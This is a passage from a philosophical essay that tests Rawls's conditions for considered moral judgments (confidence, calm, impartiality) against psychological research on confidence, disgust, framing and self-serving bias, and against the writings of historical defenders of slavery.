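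An obvious explanation is that people dislike being in a minority. However, Koriat and Adiv predicted the pattern from a model that includes no social pressure. In the model, a person who has to accept or reject a statement calls to mind a small sample of considerations, up to seven, and goes with the majority of them. If three in a row point the same way, the person stops there. Confidence depends on how one-sided the sample was. If a share *p* of the considerations favoured one answer and a share *q* favoured the other, the index of one-sidedness is

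1 − √(*pq*).

This equals 1 when every consideration points the same way, and about 0.5 when they split four to three.

The model also assumes that people in a community draw on largely the same considerations. Someone who reaches the unpopular answer has usually drawn an unusual sample of them, and even that sample is likely to include some that favor the popular answer, so the dissenter feels less sure, even in private. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz, in *Views That Are Shared With Others Are Expressed With Greater Confidence*, conclude that people can express majority views faster and more confidently even without any social influence.

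Koriat and Adiv give an example in which 70% of the available considerations favour the majority's answer and each person draws seven. In about 33% of samples, at least six considerations will favour the majority's answer, while in only 0.4% will at least six favour the minority's. We can extend the example by supposing that the majority's answer is a prejudice. About 87% of people would draw a sample that mostly favours it. If only people with at least six considerations on their side were confident enough to pass the screen, 38% of the prejudice's holders would pass, compared with 3% of its opponents. The screen would raise the prejudice's share of the judgments from 87% to nearly 99%.

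That is an extreme case, because holders and opponents differ only by chance. In the actual study, a student's own consistency had a much larger effect on confidence than agreement with others did, about 17 points against 6. Koriat and Adiv take this to mean that individuals draw on different considerations. They chose social beliefs because people do not usually have fixed answers to such statements, and they say that the model might not apply to other kinds of belief. It might not apply, for example, to a committed campaigner who already has a fixed answer about whether the cause is just.

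Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, so evidence on whether confidence follows the truth or the majority has to come from other kinds of questions. Koriat (2011) used perceptual comparisons, which do have correct answers, and found that confidence depended on how many people made a choice, not on whether it was correct. Koriat (2008) had already found this for general-knowledge questions. Confident answers are more accurate only when people consistently choose the correct answer. *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response* (2024) concludes more generally that confidence tracks how reliably a person would make the same choice, and accuracy only indirectly.

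If moral confidence works in a similar way, de Maagt's hesitant dissenter is a typical case. The dissenter may have grown up hearing the same sermons and jokes as everyone else, and these still come to mind alongside whatever prompted the doubt. A ten-point gap alone would exclude few dissenters if the threshold for confidence were low, but a strict threshold would exclude more of them than of their neighbours.

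Confidence can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the case itself, such as how it is worded. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) argues that even if these framing effects seldom change which intuition people have, we still need to account for their effect on how strong the intuition is. This matters for a confidence condition because a change of wording could push a judgment below the threshold while the person's opinion stayed the same.

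### Noise and shared error

Tests of confidence and of stability over time will often screen out judgments made on a whim, but a prejudice held since childhood will usually pass both. Asking the person again cannot expose the prejudice, because they consult the same memories and assumptions each time.

Asking again can even make a shared prejudice more common among the judgments that pass. Suppose that everyone in a society wavers, and that each person has an 80% chance of endorsing the prejudice each time they are asked. If we ask everyone twice, 64% will endorse it both times, 4% will reject it both times, and 32% will switch. After we discard those who switched, the prejudice accounts for 94% of the remaining judgments. If instead 80% firmly hold the prejudice and 20% firmly reject it, nobody switches and its share stays at 80%. Retesting reduces the prejudice's share only if its holders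 waver more than its opponents and so pass less often. That could happen when a prejudice is dying out and many people hold it only from habit.

The agreement condition can detect an error peculiar to one person, which the other two conditions miss. A judge who is harsh on tenants because of a bad experience as a landlord may be confident and consistent, so the error shows only when the judge's decisions are compared with those of others. But if nearly everyone makes the same error, the condition excludes the judgment of the few who don't. Rawls asked for agreement only "by and large", so the majority's judgment would count as stable despite a few dissenters, whose own judgment could not pass until most competent judges accepted it.

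Much therefore depends on whom we include in the comparison. Rawls wanted evidence from "other times" and "other places". Such evidence could expose an error, such as a prejudice, that almost everyone in one society shares, provided that other societies do not share it and that we are willing to count their members as competent judges.

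## Calm and careful deliberation

A person can be sure of a judgment, and repeat it every week, while being angry, in a hurry or wrong about the facts. A considered judgment requires that the person is not frightened or upset, has given the question enough time and attention, and knows the relevant facts. Defining a considered judgment as a calm one does not distinguish these three requirements.

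A person can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In the tannery case, a councillor who lives far from the stream may feel calm after reading the file for a minute. A doctor from the same distant town, who has treated the sick children and spent a year studying the water tests, may be furious. Neither has anything to gain. If we screen only for emotion, we keep the councillor's judgment and discard the doctor's.

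### The case for each requirement

The argument against judging when upset rests mostly on ordinary experience. People say things in anger that they take back the next day, and we accept "I was frightened" as an excuse for a bad decision. Brophy (2009), in *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, counts emotionality among the conditions that commonly distort judgments. People who suspect that emotion is distorting their judgment often put off deciding, or try to see the case differently by imagining themselves in someone else's position.

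With time and attention, a person can look for opposing reasons and notice when one judgment conflicts with another. In Koriat and Adiv's model of confidence, people consult only a handful of considerations before they answer. More time would help only if it brought different considerations to mind.

The case for knowing the facts seems the strongest of the three. If the councillor thinks the waste is harmless and it isn't, a chemist can correct the mistake without taking any moral view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modest constraint of this kind, which would exclude judgments that are logically inconsistent or rest on empirical error. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium resist constraints on what people may believe at the outset, because they think the process itself should settle what counts as a good reason for a belief. This objection is stronger against requiring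 people to justify every moral judgment in advance than against correcting their factual errors.

However, people can't easily apply this requirement to themselves. They can usually tell that they are upset or rushed, but not that they are missing a fact nobody has mentioned to them. If everyone in the town believes the stream is clean, each resident may reasonably feel well informed.

The requirements can also conflict. A councillor who visits the sick children will know more but may well come away upset. He could wait a week before deciding, but the surest way to stay calm would be not to visit them at all.

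### Does a passing emotion distort moral judgment?

Psychologists have tested this mainly with disgust. A bad smell can disgust people when nobody has done anything wrong, whereas anger usually involves the thought that somebody has. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that disgust therefore allows a cleaner test of what a feeling does by itself. If a bad smell in the room makes people judge a theft more harshly, they are reacting to the smell, since the theft is no worse.

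Early experiments seemed to show that disgust unrelated to an act can make people judge it more harshly. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained their word. The review *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* recounts one story that involved no wrongdoing, in which Dan, a student council representative, often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of those who felt disgust as they read it found fault with him, and one wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something". Other experimenters used a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, a revolting film scene or a bitter drink. Several found an effect only in some participants, such as those who pay close attention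 to their bodily sensations.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such experiments, including unpublished ones. The average effect was small, and the unpublished experiments showed almost none. When they corrected the published results for studies that seemed to be missing, the effect disappeared.

However, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a newer review that combined 101 studies, found a small-to-medium effect overall. But it included only peer-reviewed work, and many of the studies measured how easily people feel disgust in general instead of making them feel it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's judgments vary.

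| Evidence | Average effect on harshness |
|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin: all 50 experiments | 0.11 |
| Published experiments only | 0.17 |
| Unpublished experiments only | 0.03 |
| Published experiments, corrected for missing studies | −0.01 |
| Salvo and colleagues: 61 studies of temporary disgust | 0.30 |
| 40 studies of people's general tendency to feel disgust | 0.54 |

Salvo and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in their full set of studies, but the results varied widely. In eight studies where the disgust had no particular target and participants judged other people, the average effect was −0.03.

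Large replications avoid some of these problems, because the researchers commit to a method before they know the result. The original bitter-drink experiment had 57 participants and found that the drink made judgments harsher by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated it with 1,137 people in 11 studies. Participants did find the drink disgusting. On a 100-point scale of wrongness, their average rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after sweet fruit punch. Some analyses found a significant difference between the bitter drink and water, but disgust is a poor explanation because the punch had at least as large an effect.

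The original data also look weaker than the published article suggested. According to the reanalysis *From the GRIM archive* (2025), the researchers had also asked how appalling each act was. The drinks made no significant difference to the answers, which the article never mentioned.

Johnson, Wortman and colleagues found no direct effect of disgust on the severity of moral judgments in two studies with 1,412 participants. Related experiments had suggested that feeling clean makes people more lenient, by 0.60 and 0.85 standard deviations. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) repeated these experiments with larger samples and found effects close to zero. Schnall replied in *Clean Data* that participants in the replications gave so many extreme ratings that any effect would have been hard to detect.

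This is weak evidence that a passing feeling of disgust distorts moral judgment. A more reliable finding is that people who are more prone to disgust tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, reviewed data on 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. The disgust may not cause the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people with severe moral standards may notice more dirt and bad manners, or that political conservatism may contribute to both traits. An easily disgusted person can still judge while calm, so a screen for passing moods would miss the influence of temperament.

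None of these experiments frightened or enraged participants, so Rawls may still be right about intense fear or anger, which would be hard to test ethically.

### Does reflection correct mistakes?

If careful thought corrects moral judgments, professional philosophers' judgments should be less biased than other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them PhDs, with 921 academics from other fields. They tested whether judgments changed with the order in which people read cases or the wording of a choice, two influences that hardly anyone would defend.

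They tested the effect of order with the trolley problem. Each participant rated diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five, and either pushing a man into its path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. Of those who rated the push, 24% gave it the same moral rating as the diversion when the diversion came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. Ratings of the diversion changed most. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), it averaged 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second.

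To test the effect of wording, the researchers described a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. Participants could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some read how many people would be saved under each option and others read how many would die, but the outcomes were the same. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths and 32% when they were described in terms of people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

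The researchers told half of the participants to reflect on arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question. These participants took about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 for the first one. Reflection changed some answers, as 39% of this group rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the effects of order or wording.

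Expertise did not protect philosophers from order effects either. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when the diversion came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of other philosophers. The effect was larger among the specialists, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem did no better than those who did not, which is a problem for using introspection to test whether a judgment is stable.

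The influence may also spread from judgments to the principles people fit to them. Among philosophers who had read the trapdoor case, 32% said it was better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. The order of the cases made no such difference to the principles philosophers accepted, although it had in the researchers' earlier study.

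One objection is that the answers about disasters were reasonable. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect when participants read about a second disaster. Instead, their second answers shifted towards what people had said under the opposite wording.

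The more serious limitation is that the pause lasted only a minute or two. The study is therefore better evidence about short compulsory pauses, which could easily be added to a form for rating AI outputs, than about months of thought and argument. The researchers also chose problems known to produce these effects. Still, many of the philosophers had been thinking about such cases for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they are still inclined to believe that enough expertise would protect people, but they have found no evidence of it.

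Part of the explanation may be that each participant saw the cases in only one order, so they had no other answers to compare with their own. Someone who grew up among people with the same prejudice is in a similar position. An argument or an outsider might show them how their upbringing affected them, but the help would then come from that argument or outsider, not from the extra time.

### Anger as evidence

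Anger at an injustice is provoked by the case a person is judging, unlike the effects of bad smells or the order of questions. Rechnitzer and Schmidt draw on three philosophers to argue that requiring calm can exclude useful evidence. They cite Christine Tappolet's *Emotions, Value, and Agency* (2016) as an example of the view that an emotion can be a reason for a moral judgment, although other reasons may defeat it. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) introduced the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people lack the concepts they need to describe a wrong. In a 1980 essay on anger and naming, Naomi Scheman gave an example of emotion pointing to an injustice that people could not yet articulate.

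Suppose a typist in 1955 has a manager who keeps touching her shoulders and remarking on her figure. The phrase "sexual harassment" is not yet in use, and her colleagues call his behaviour flirting. She can't say what is wrong with it, but it makes her furious, while a friendly compliment from another man in the office does not. Her anger seems to respond to a real difference between the two men's behaviour that she has no words for. If we admit only judgments that people make in a calm mood, we exclude hers because of the anger that alerted her to the problem.

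Anger doesn't prove that a judgment is correct. The manager may be just as furious if she complains, and people who lose an unfair advantage often feel wronged. Brophy accepts that emotion sometimes makes a judgment more credible instead of less, but we can't tell from the feeling alone which effect it has had. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would therefore admit both judgments and consider the role of emotion while adjusting them.

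A defender of Rawls can reply that his condition restricts when the typist makes her judgment, not what first prompted it. She can go home, calm down and ask herself again whether the manager is wronging her. If she still thinks so, her calm judgment counts. The manager has to do the same, and he may no longer be outraged by the end of the evening. This is a good reply when the upset is brief and the person can think clearly about it afterwards.

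Waiting works less well when the injury continues. The typist goes back to the same office every day and may not be calm about it for years, while colleagues whom nobody touches can easily stay calm. People who think the manager's behaviour is harmless will then pass the screen more often than people who think it is wrong, and their view will become more common among the judgments that count. Waiting narrows this gap only if it calms the objectors. The same problem is far worse with the testimony of enslaved people.

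The reply also depends on the assumption that a person will still hold a sound judgment after calming down. Once the typist is calm, she has to assess her anger using the ideas available to her, and in her office those ideas suggest that the manager is being friendly and she is being oversensitive. She may decide that she overreacted. If she still faintly suspects that she was right, the confidence condition may exclude that suspicion too.

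Her colleagues may be calm only because nothing has happened to them. Under Rawls's 1971 conditions, their calm counts the same as that of someone who has thought hard about her position. In 1951 he also required sympathetic knowledge, so a colleague would at least have had to imagine being touched at work every day before their judgment could count.

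## Impartiality and freedom from self-interest

Both the typist's anger and her self-interest count against her judgment. If her colleagues come to agree with her, the manager will have to leave her alone, so she would benefit and the manager would lose out. Rawls's 1971 conditions let us set aside both of their judgments, even if both people are calm, and rely on colleagues who have nothing at stake.

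The word "impartiality" covers at least four requirements. We may want a judge who faces no reward or punishment for the verdict, who will not gain personally from its results, whose group will not gain from them, or who gives everybody's interests equal weight.

### Four ways to be partial

The tannery case shows that these can occur separately. An official who has taken a bribe from the owner keeps the money even if the council overrules him, whereas a shareholder gains only if the tannery stays open. A retired tanner with a secure pension gains nothing either way, but his brothers still work there. A visitor with no ties to the town might think that the families downstream, who arrived recently, matter less than people whose grandparents were born there.

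| Judge | Source of partiality | Do the 1951 conditions exclude the judgment? | Do the 1971 conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribed official | Reward for the verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Shareholder | Personal gain | Yes | Yes |
| Retired tanner | Benefit to his group | No, though he should allow for his loyalties | No |
| Visitor | Unequal weight | Only if he has not carefully imagined the families' interests | No |

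In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls says he designed the tests for punishment and gain to exclude judgments in which people have to weigh one of their own interests. The second test covers only "immediate and personal" gains, so the tanner passes. Rawls also requires judges to examine every interest as carefully as if it were their own, but this doesn't settle how much each interest should count. In 1971 he worries about "excessive attention to our own interests". We could stretch "our own" to cover a family or a social class, but he mentions only cases where we ourselves stand to gain.

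Loyalty to a group can affect even what people see. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a contentious football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. A condition that excludes only people who stand to gain personally would have admitted all of these students as judges of the game.

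### Why equal weight is not a condition

Admitting only judgments that weigh everyone's interests equally would exclude many prejudices, because many consist in giving some people's interests too little weight. But it would also settle some moral questions before anybody had examined them. Suppose a mother judges that she may rescue her own child from a river before two children she doesn't know. Her judgment would be excluded, and a theory that lets parents favour their own children would lose some of its best evidence.

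Rawls refused to define competent judges by the principles they hold, because their agreement with those principles would then prove nothing. Similarly, if we keep only judgments that give everyone equal weight, their fit with principles of equal weight does little to support those principles.

Philosophers also disagree about what an impartial point of view is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* counts Adam Smith's impartial spectator, Kant's categorical imperative procedure, Rousseau's general will and Henry Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe" as different versions of it. Using one of them to screen judgments would favour the moral theories associated with it.

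The ban on personal gain is much less partisan. Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out that it does not commit anyone to Rawls's original position, since intuitions that support utilitarianism can pass too. They also consider a moral argument for the ban, that judgments made from self-interest are not moral judgments and so are irrelevant to moral philosophy. Even if this argument is right, it need not exclude the mother's judgment, since she may sincerely think that any parent could do the same.

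The idea that everybody matters equally can still enter the process as a judgment. Someone who is sure of it can compare it with the mother's conviction and decide which to revise.

### What a stake does to a sense of fairness

Self-interest can influence people even when what they say sounds fair. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which Messick and Sentis told people that they had worked either seven or ten hours and that someone else had worked the other shift. The seven-hour worker received $25. On average, people told they had worked ten hours thought $35.24 was fair pay for that shift, while those told they had worked seven thought $30.29 was fair.

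An equal hourly rate would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal pay would give both workers $25 each. So people who had worked longer came close to an equal hourly rate, while the others averaged very close to halfway between the two rules. Both rules are reasonable enough to defend in public, and a person could easily prefer the more profitable one without noticing that profit was the reason.

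Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues studied this kind of bias in a series of bargaining experiments. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages about a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000, and assigned one student to each side. Each student guessed how much a judge who read the same pages had awarded, and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes. If they failed, they had to accept the judge's award, which was $30,560.

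On average, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. The students had no reason to exaggerate, because the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses. So they had the desire to judge correctly that Rawls asks for, but they were still biased. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much less likely to settle. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, similarly found that simulated strikes lasted longer when negotiators' views of fairness were more biased.

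Warning students about the bias made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This is discouraging for Rawls's 1951 requirement that judges know their own leanings and try to allow for them, because a general warning may only make people suspicious of others.

A more specific exercise worked better. Babcock and colleagues asked some of their students to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated.

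| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |

These percentages come from only nine pairs and one pair, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher than they expect, which may have hinted at the answer the experimenters wanted. But earlier studies of other biases also found that people judge better when they have to think of reasons against their own view. The fair hearing that Rawls required in 1951, and later left out, would give such reasons even to a judge who could not think of any.

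### When the stake comes or goes

The experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) varied when the students learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the case, while others found out only after they had read it, guessed the award and said what was fair. About 28% of the pairs who knew from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who found out later. According to Autor's lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the hypothesis behind the design was that people find it easier to interpret evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

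Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success. They also found that the self-serving way students weighed the legal arguments fully explained the difference in settlements. The direction of the effect seems plausible, but the original experiment probably overestimated its size.

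In this experiment, some of the students formed a view before they had a stake. Rawls's condition depends on a different assumption, that a stake stops mattering once it is gone. If a shareholder studies the tannery case for a month, sells her shares on Monday and gives her judgment on Tuesday, her judgment passes because she no longer stands to gain.

There is some evidence that a judgment shouldn't count as impartial just because the person making it has nothing to gain. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which people took on a role in a legal case, then gave their own verdicts when they expected to help the judge draft an opinion. Their verdicts leaned towards the side they had started on. In another experiment, people acting for either a university or a student investigated an accusation that the student had cheated.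 Their roles biased them even though the experimenters had told them to be fair and objective. Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the bias persists after people have given up the role, and with it any motive to distort their view.

Spamann suggests that the cause is coherence-based reasoning, in which people adjust their view of each piece of evidence until it fits the conclusion they are leaning towards. Once everything fits, they can hold the conclusion even without the original motive. Reflective equilibrium also asks people to make their judgments fit together, so it might strengthen this kind of bias. Memory may contribute too. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* gives the example of an auditor who has told a client to keep her firm because she can help the client succeed. She will probably recall those arguments when she has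 to report on whether the client's business is likely to survive.

A better condition would exclude people, like the shareholder, who had a stake when they learned the facts and formed their view. It would be much harder to apply to interests that come with a person's sex, colour or class at birth, because there may be no earlier, unbiased view to go back to.

### Judging from behind a veil

People who can't get rid of a stake can try to imagine that they don't know what it is. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested this in seven experiments with 6,261 people, reported in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. Some participants first asked themselves what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, and then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma.

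One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the man is pushed, and a one-in-six chance otherwise. Participants who first thought about the case this way were more likely to approve of the push. The exercise also made people more likely to favour the greater good in a medical dilemma, a real choice between charities and a question about self-driving cars.

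However, the participants were never going to be on the footbridge or the track, so they had no personal stake to remove. The exercise seems to have changed how they weighed other people's interests. It also favours one way of weighing them, since anyone who has equal odds of being each person and wants to survive will prefer to save the larger number. People behind Rawls's own veil don't know the odds, and he argued that they would reject utilitarianism. So using either veil to screen judgments would bring back the problem with requiring equal weight.

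A 2021 paper by Huang and colleagues comes closer to testing self-interest. Participants judged whether hospitals short of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic should give priority to younger patients. Older participants tended to oppose this, but those who first imagined not knowing whether they would be young or old tended to support it. The team found this with 414 people and again with 1,276. The older participants had been old for some time, so the result suggests that imagination can counteract even a long-standing personal interest. But the researchers compared different groups of people, so they did not observe anyone changing their mind. The exercise may have given older participants a new argument for saving the young as well as reducing their bias.

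Self-interest can also lead people to a fair answer. In *Three assumptions of Rawlsian reflective equilibrium*, Edward adapts an example from Rawls in which the hostess of a party cuts a cake and must take the last piece. Because she wants a large slice, she cuts the cake equally and tells her guests that this is fair, though she is thinking mainly of herself. Edward doubts that Rawls can call her judgment distorted. A defender of the condition could reply that self-interest creates a risk of error but doesn't make every judgment it influences wrong. Even so, excluding the hostess's judgment would mean losing a sound one.

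### The person of colour's judgment

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave a much more serious example in 2010. They considered the judgment that nobody should receive less consideration because they are a person of colour, and asked what happens when a person of colour makes it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A judgment is not a considered judgment if the person making it stands to gain.
2. A person of colour has a strong interest in its being true that colour should not lower anyone's consideration.
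3. Her judgment that it is true therefore seems to fail the condition, and she should leave it out.
4. But she will usually be well justified in believing it, even though it is in her interest.
5. She may therefore rely on it, and would be making a mistake if she set it aside.
6. So the condition excludes a judgment that it should admit.

One could object that the third step does not follow, because having an interest in a claim's being true is different from gaining by judging it true. In 1951 Rawls had in mind someone deciding a real dispute, who might profit from the decision. A woman thinking about justice at home is not deciding a dispute, and her thinking brings her no immediate benefit.

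But if we read the condition this narrowly, the tannery's shareholder would also pass whenever she judged the case privately. The bargaining experiments suggest that she shouldn't. The students gained nothing by guessing too high or too low, and could lose a reward for accuracy by doing so, but their interest in the dispute still biased their guesses. If the condition is meant to guard against this influence, it has to cover people's interests more broadly, and then Kelly and McGrath's example is a problem for it.

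White people may have a stake in judgments about racial discrimination too, if their society gives them preference. Applied consistently, the condition would then exclude almost everybody's judgments on the subject, including Rawls's fixed point that racial discrimination is unjust. In practice, people are more likely to notice the interest of those who are complaining. Suppose that in a society of 1,000 people, 600 of the 800 white people hold a racial prejudice, and the other 200 white people and all 200 people of colour reject it. If we exclude only the people of colour because their stake is obvious, the share of judgments that favour the prejudice rises from 60% to 75%.

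### Using other judgments instead

Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, defends Rawls by arguing that the person of colour can set her judgment aside without losing anything. She can start from judgments in which she has less of a stake, for example that a university was wrong to fire Sally for her height, David for his weight and John-Peter for his tattoo, none of which affected their work. He thinks any general principles that account for these judgments will also forbid discrimination by skin colour, so her own judgment will follow from them anyway.

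This works only if she arrives at a sufficiently general principle. "Employers must not penalise workers for traits that don't affect the job" covers colour. But the cases of Sally, David and John-Peter fit equally well with the same principle plus an exception for jobs that custom reserves for one race. The exception looks arbitrary to us, but many people in a society that shares the prejudice would think they had good reasons for it. The judgment she has set aside is the most direct objection to that exception.

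Edward acknowledges in a footnote that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they may need explicit rules against discrimination, and he thinks Rawls's philosophy is poorly suited to taking this kind of history into account.

His substitutes seem more useful as a check. If she would also object to the same treatment of a short or tattooed colleague, this is some evidence that self-interest does not explain her view about colour. She can then keep the original judgment and use it to test principles directly.

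### Asking whether she would agree if unaffected

Rechnitzer and Schmidt think Kelly and McGrath's example relies on an uncharitable interpretation of Rawls. On their more generous reading, people should consider a judgment as neutrally as they can and ask whether they would still agree with it if it did not affect them. The condition would exclude the judgment only if they hold it exclusively out of self-interest. A person of colour can easily pass this test, since she has plenty of reasons besides self-interest to think that skin colour should not matter.

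Most people who are biased can also say that they would make the same judgment if they were neutral. The plaintiffs in the bargaining experiments would probably have said that they would still expect the same award. Few people hold a moral view only out of self-interest, and those who do rarely know it. A landlord who opposes rent control can sincerely cite property rights and the supply of housing.

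The question itself can also lead people to discard sound judgments. Suppose a person of colour in a deeply prejudiced society asks whether she would still reject the prejudice if she were white. Judging by her white neighbours, she may conclude that she probably wouldn't. But that could be because she would know less about what the prejudice does to people. If she discards her judgment for that reason, the test will exclude it in the kind of society where it is most needed. It would be safer to ask whether her current reasons would still be good ones if she were white.

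A more searching question for people who benefit from a practice, or whom it does not affect, is whether they would accept it if they were its victims. Rechnitzer and Schmidt suggest something like this in a footnote, where they wonder whether someone who believed in random killing would agree to being killed at random. Like the exercise of listing weaknesses in one's own case, the question directs attention to what a person has a motive to overlook. But it cannot be a simple pass-or-fail test either, because a judge who sends a thief to prison would probably want to go free in the thief's place, and the sentence may still be just.

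Rechnitzer and Schmidt ultimately don't want to use even their own reading as a screen. They think an immediate judgment such as "I am being treated unfairly here" should enter the process, because nobody can tell beforehand whether it rests purely on self-interest. If it does, the person can only discover this and revise the judgment while still considering it.

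## Would the conditions have excluded support for slavery?

Defenders of slavery left enough writing for us to test Rawls's conditions against judgments people actually made. His 1971 list requires a person to judge confidently, calmly and with nothing to gain. Slavery is a good test because hardly anyone now thinks its defenders were right, yet many seem to have been sincere. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, the American philosopher describes "endless volumes" in which slaveholders argued that their slaves were perfectly content and better off than poor workers in the North.

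But the conditions concern states of mind, and a text shows only what someone chose to write or say. A senator who sounds certain may have private doubts. We can usually find out whether these people owned slaves, but for some of them we can only guess whether they were confident or calm.

### Slaveholders and a slave trader

In *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether anyone is a slave by nature or whether all slavery violates nature, and finds "no difficulty in answering". He thinks some people are natural slaves, who can follow reason in others but have none of their own, and so are better off with a master. He holds this view despite considering objections to it. He reports the view that slavery exists only by law and is therefore unjust, and he agrees that war can enslave people who don't deserve it. He also admits that nature often fails to match bodies to souls, so that a slave may not look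 like one.

Aristotle was evidently confident, and nothing in the passage suggests that he was upset. But he owned slaves, so the ban on personal gain excludes his judgment. His will survives in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, a third-century AD collection of philosophers' lives. In it, he forbids the sale of the servants who waited on him and promises them freedom at the proper age "if they deserve it". In the translation published by Diotima, he also leaves three enslaved women to Herpyllis, his companion.

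John C. Calhoun of South Carolina defended slavery as a positive good, while most earlier American defenders had tended to excuse it as a necessary evil. In a February 1837 speech, which Teaching American History publishes in abridged form as *Slavery a Positive Good*, he urged the US Senate not to receive petitions against slavery. He asked the Senate to compare an old or sick slave, cared for among family and friends, with a pauper in a European poorhouse. He said that he spoke "with full knowledge and a thorough examination of the subject".

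It is harder to tell whether he was calm. He called the abolitionists "blind fanatics", predicted that they would split the Union, and complained that the South was not alarmed enough. That could be real fear or just oratory. His stake is much clearer, since he owned slaves and told the Senate that "the honor and interests of those I represent" were involved.

The confidence condition works best in the case of Thomas Jefferson. In *Excerpt from Notes on the State of Virginia Query XIV* (1785), he offers "as a suspicion only" the idea that black people are inferior to white people in body and mind. He thought the opinion called for "great diffidence" because it would take many observations to justify and would degrade a whole race. By his own account, then, the opinion fails the confidence condition. Because he owned slaves, it also fails the condition that the person judging not stand to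 gain from the judgment.

But excluding the suspicion would achieve less than it seems. Earlier in the same passage, Jefferson says flatly that nature, not black people's condition, has produced the difference between them and white people. He is just as firm that freed slaves must leave. His plan would have freed children born after the law passed, educated them at public expense, and sent the women away at 18 and the men at 21. He also had reasons for removal that didn't depend on inferiority, such as white prejudice and black people's memories of their injuries, which he expected to make the two races fight until one exterminated the other.

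The suspicion is also a factual claim rather than a moral judgment. It would enter a wide reflective equilibrium as a background theory, and Rawls's conditions screen only considered judgments. A prejudice that the conditions would exclude as a moral judgment may therefore enter as a supposed fact about human nature.

John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an article about a lecture by Anderson, describes him as deeply religious but without moral scruples about the trade. He may never have asked himself whether the trade was wrong, and so may have had no judgment for the conditions to screen. If he did ask, the conditions would have excluded his answer because he earned income from the trade.

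Newton stopped going to sea in 1754 after an illness. He published his attack on the slave trade, *Thoughts upon the African slave trade*, in 1788, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. In it he recalled that he had felt no scruple while he worked in the trade and that no friend had suggested one. So losing his stake in the trade does not seem to have been enough to change his mind. He may also have needed other people to raise the question.

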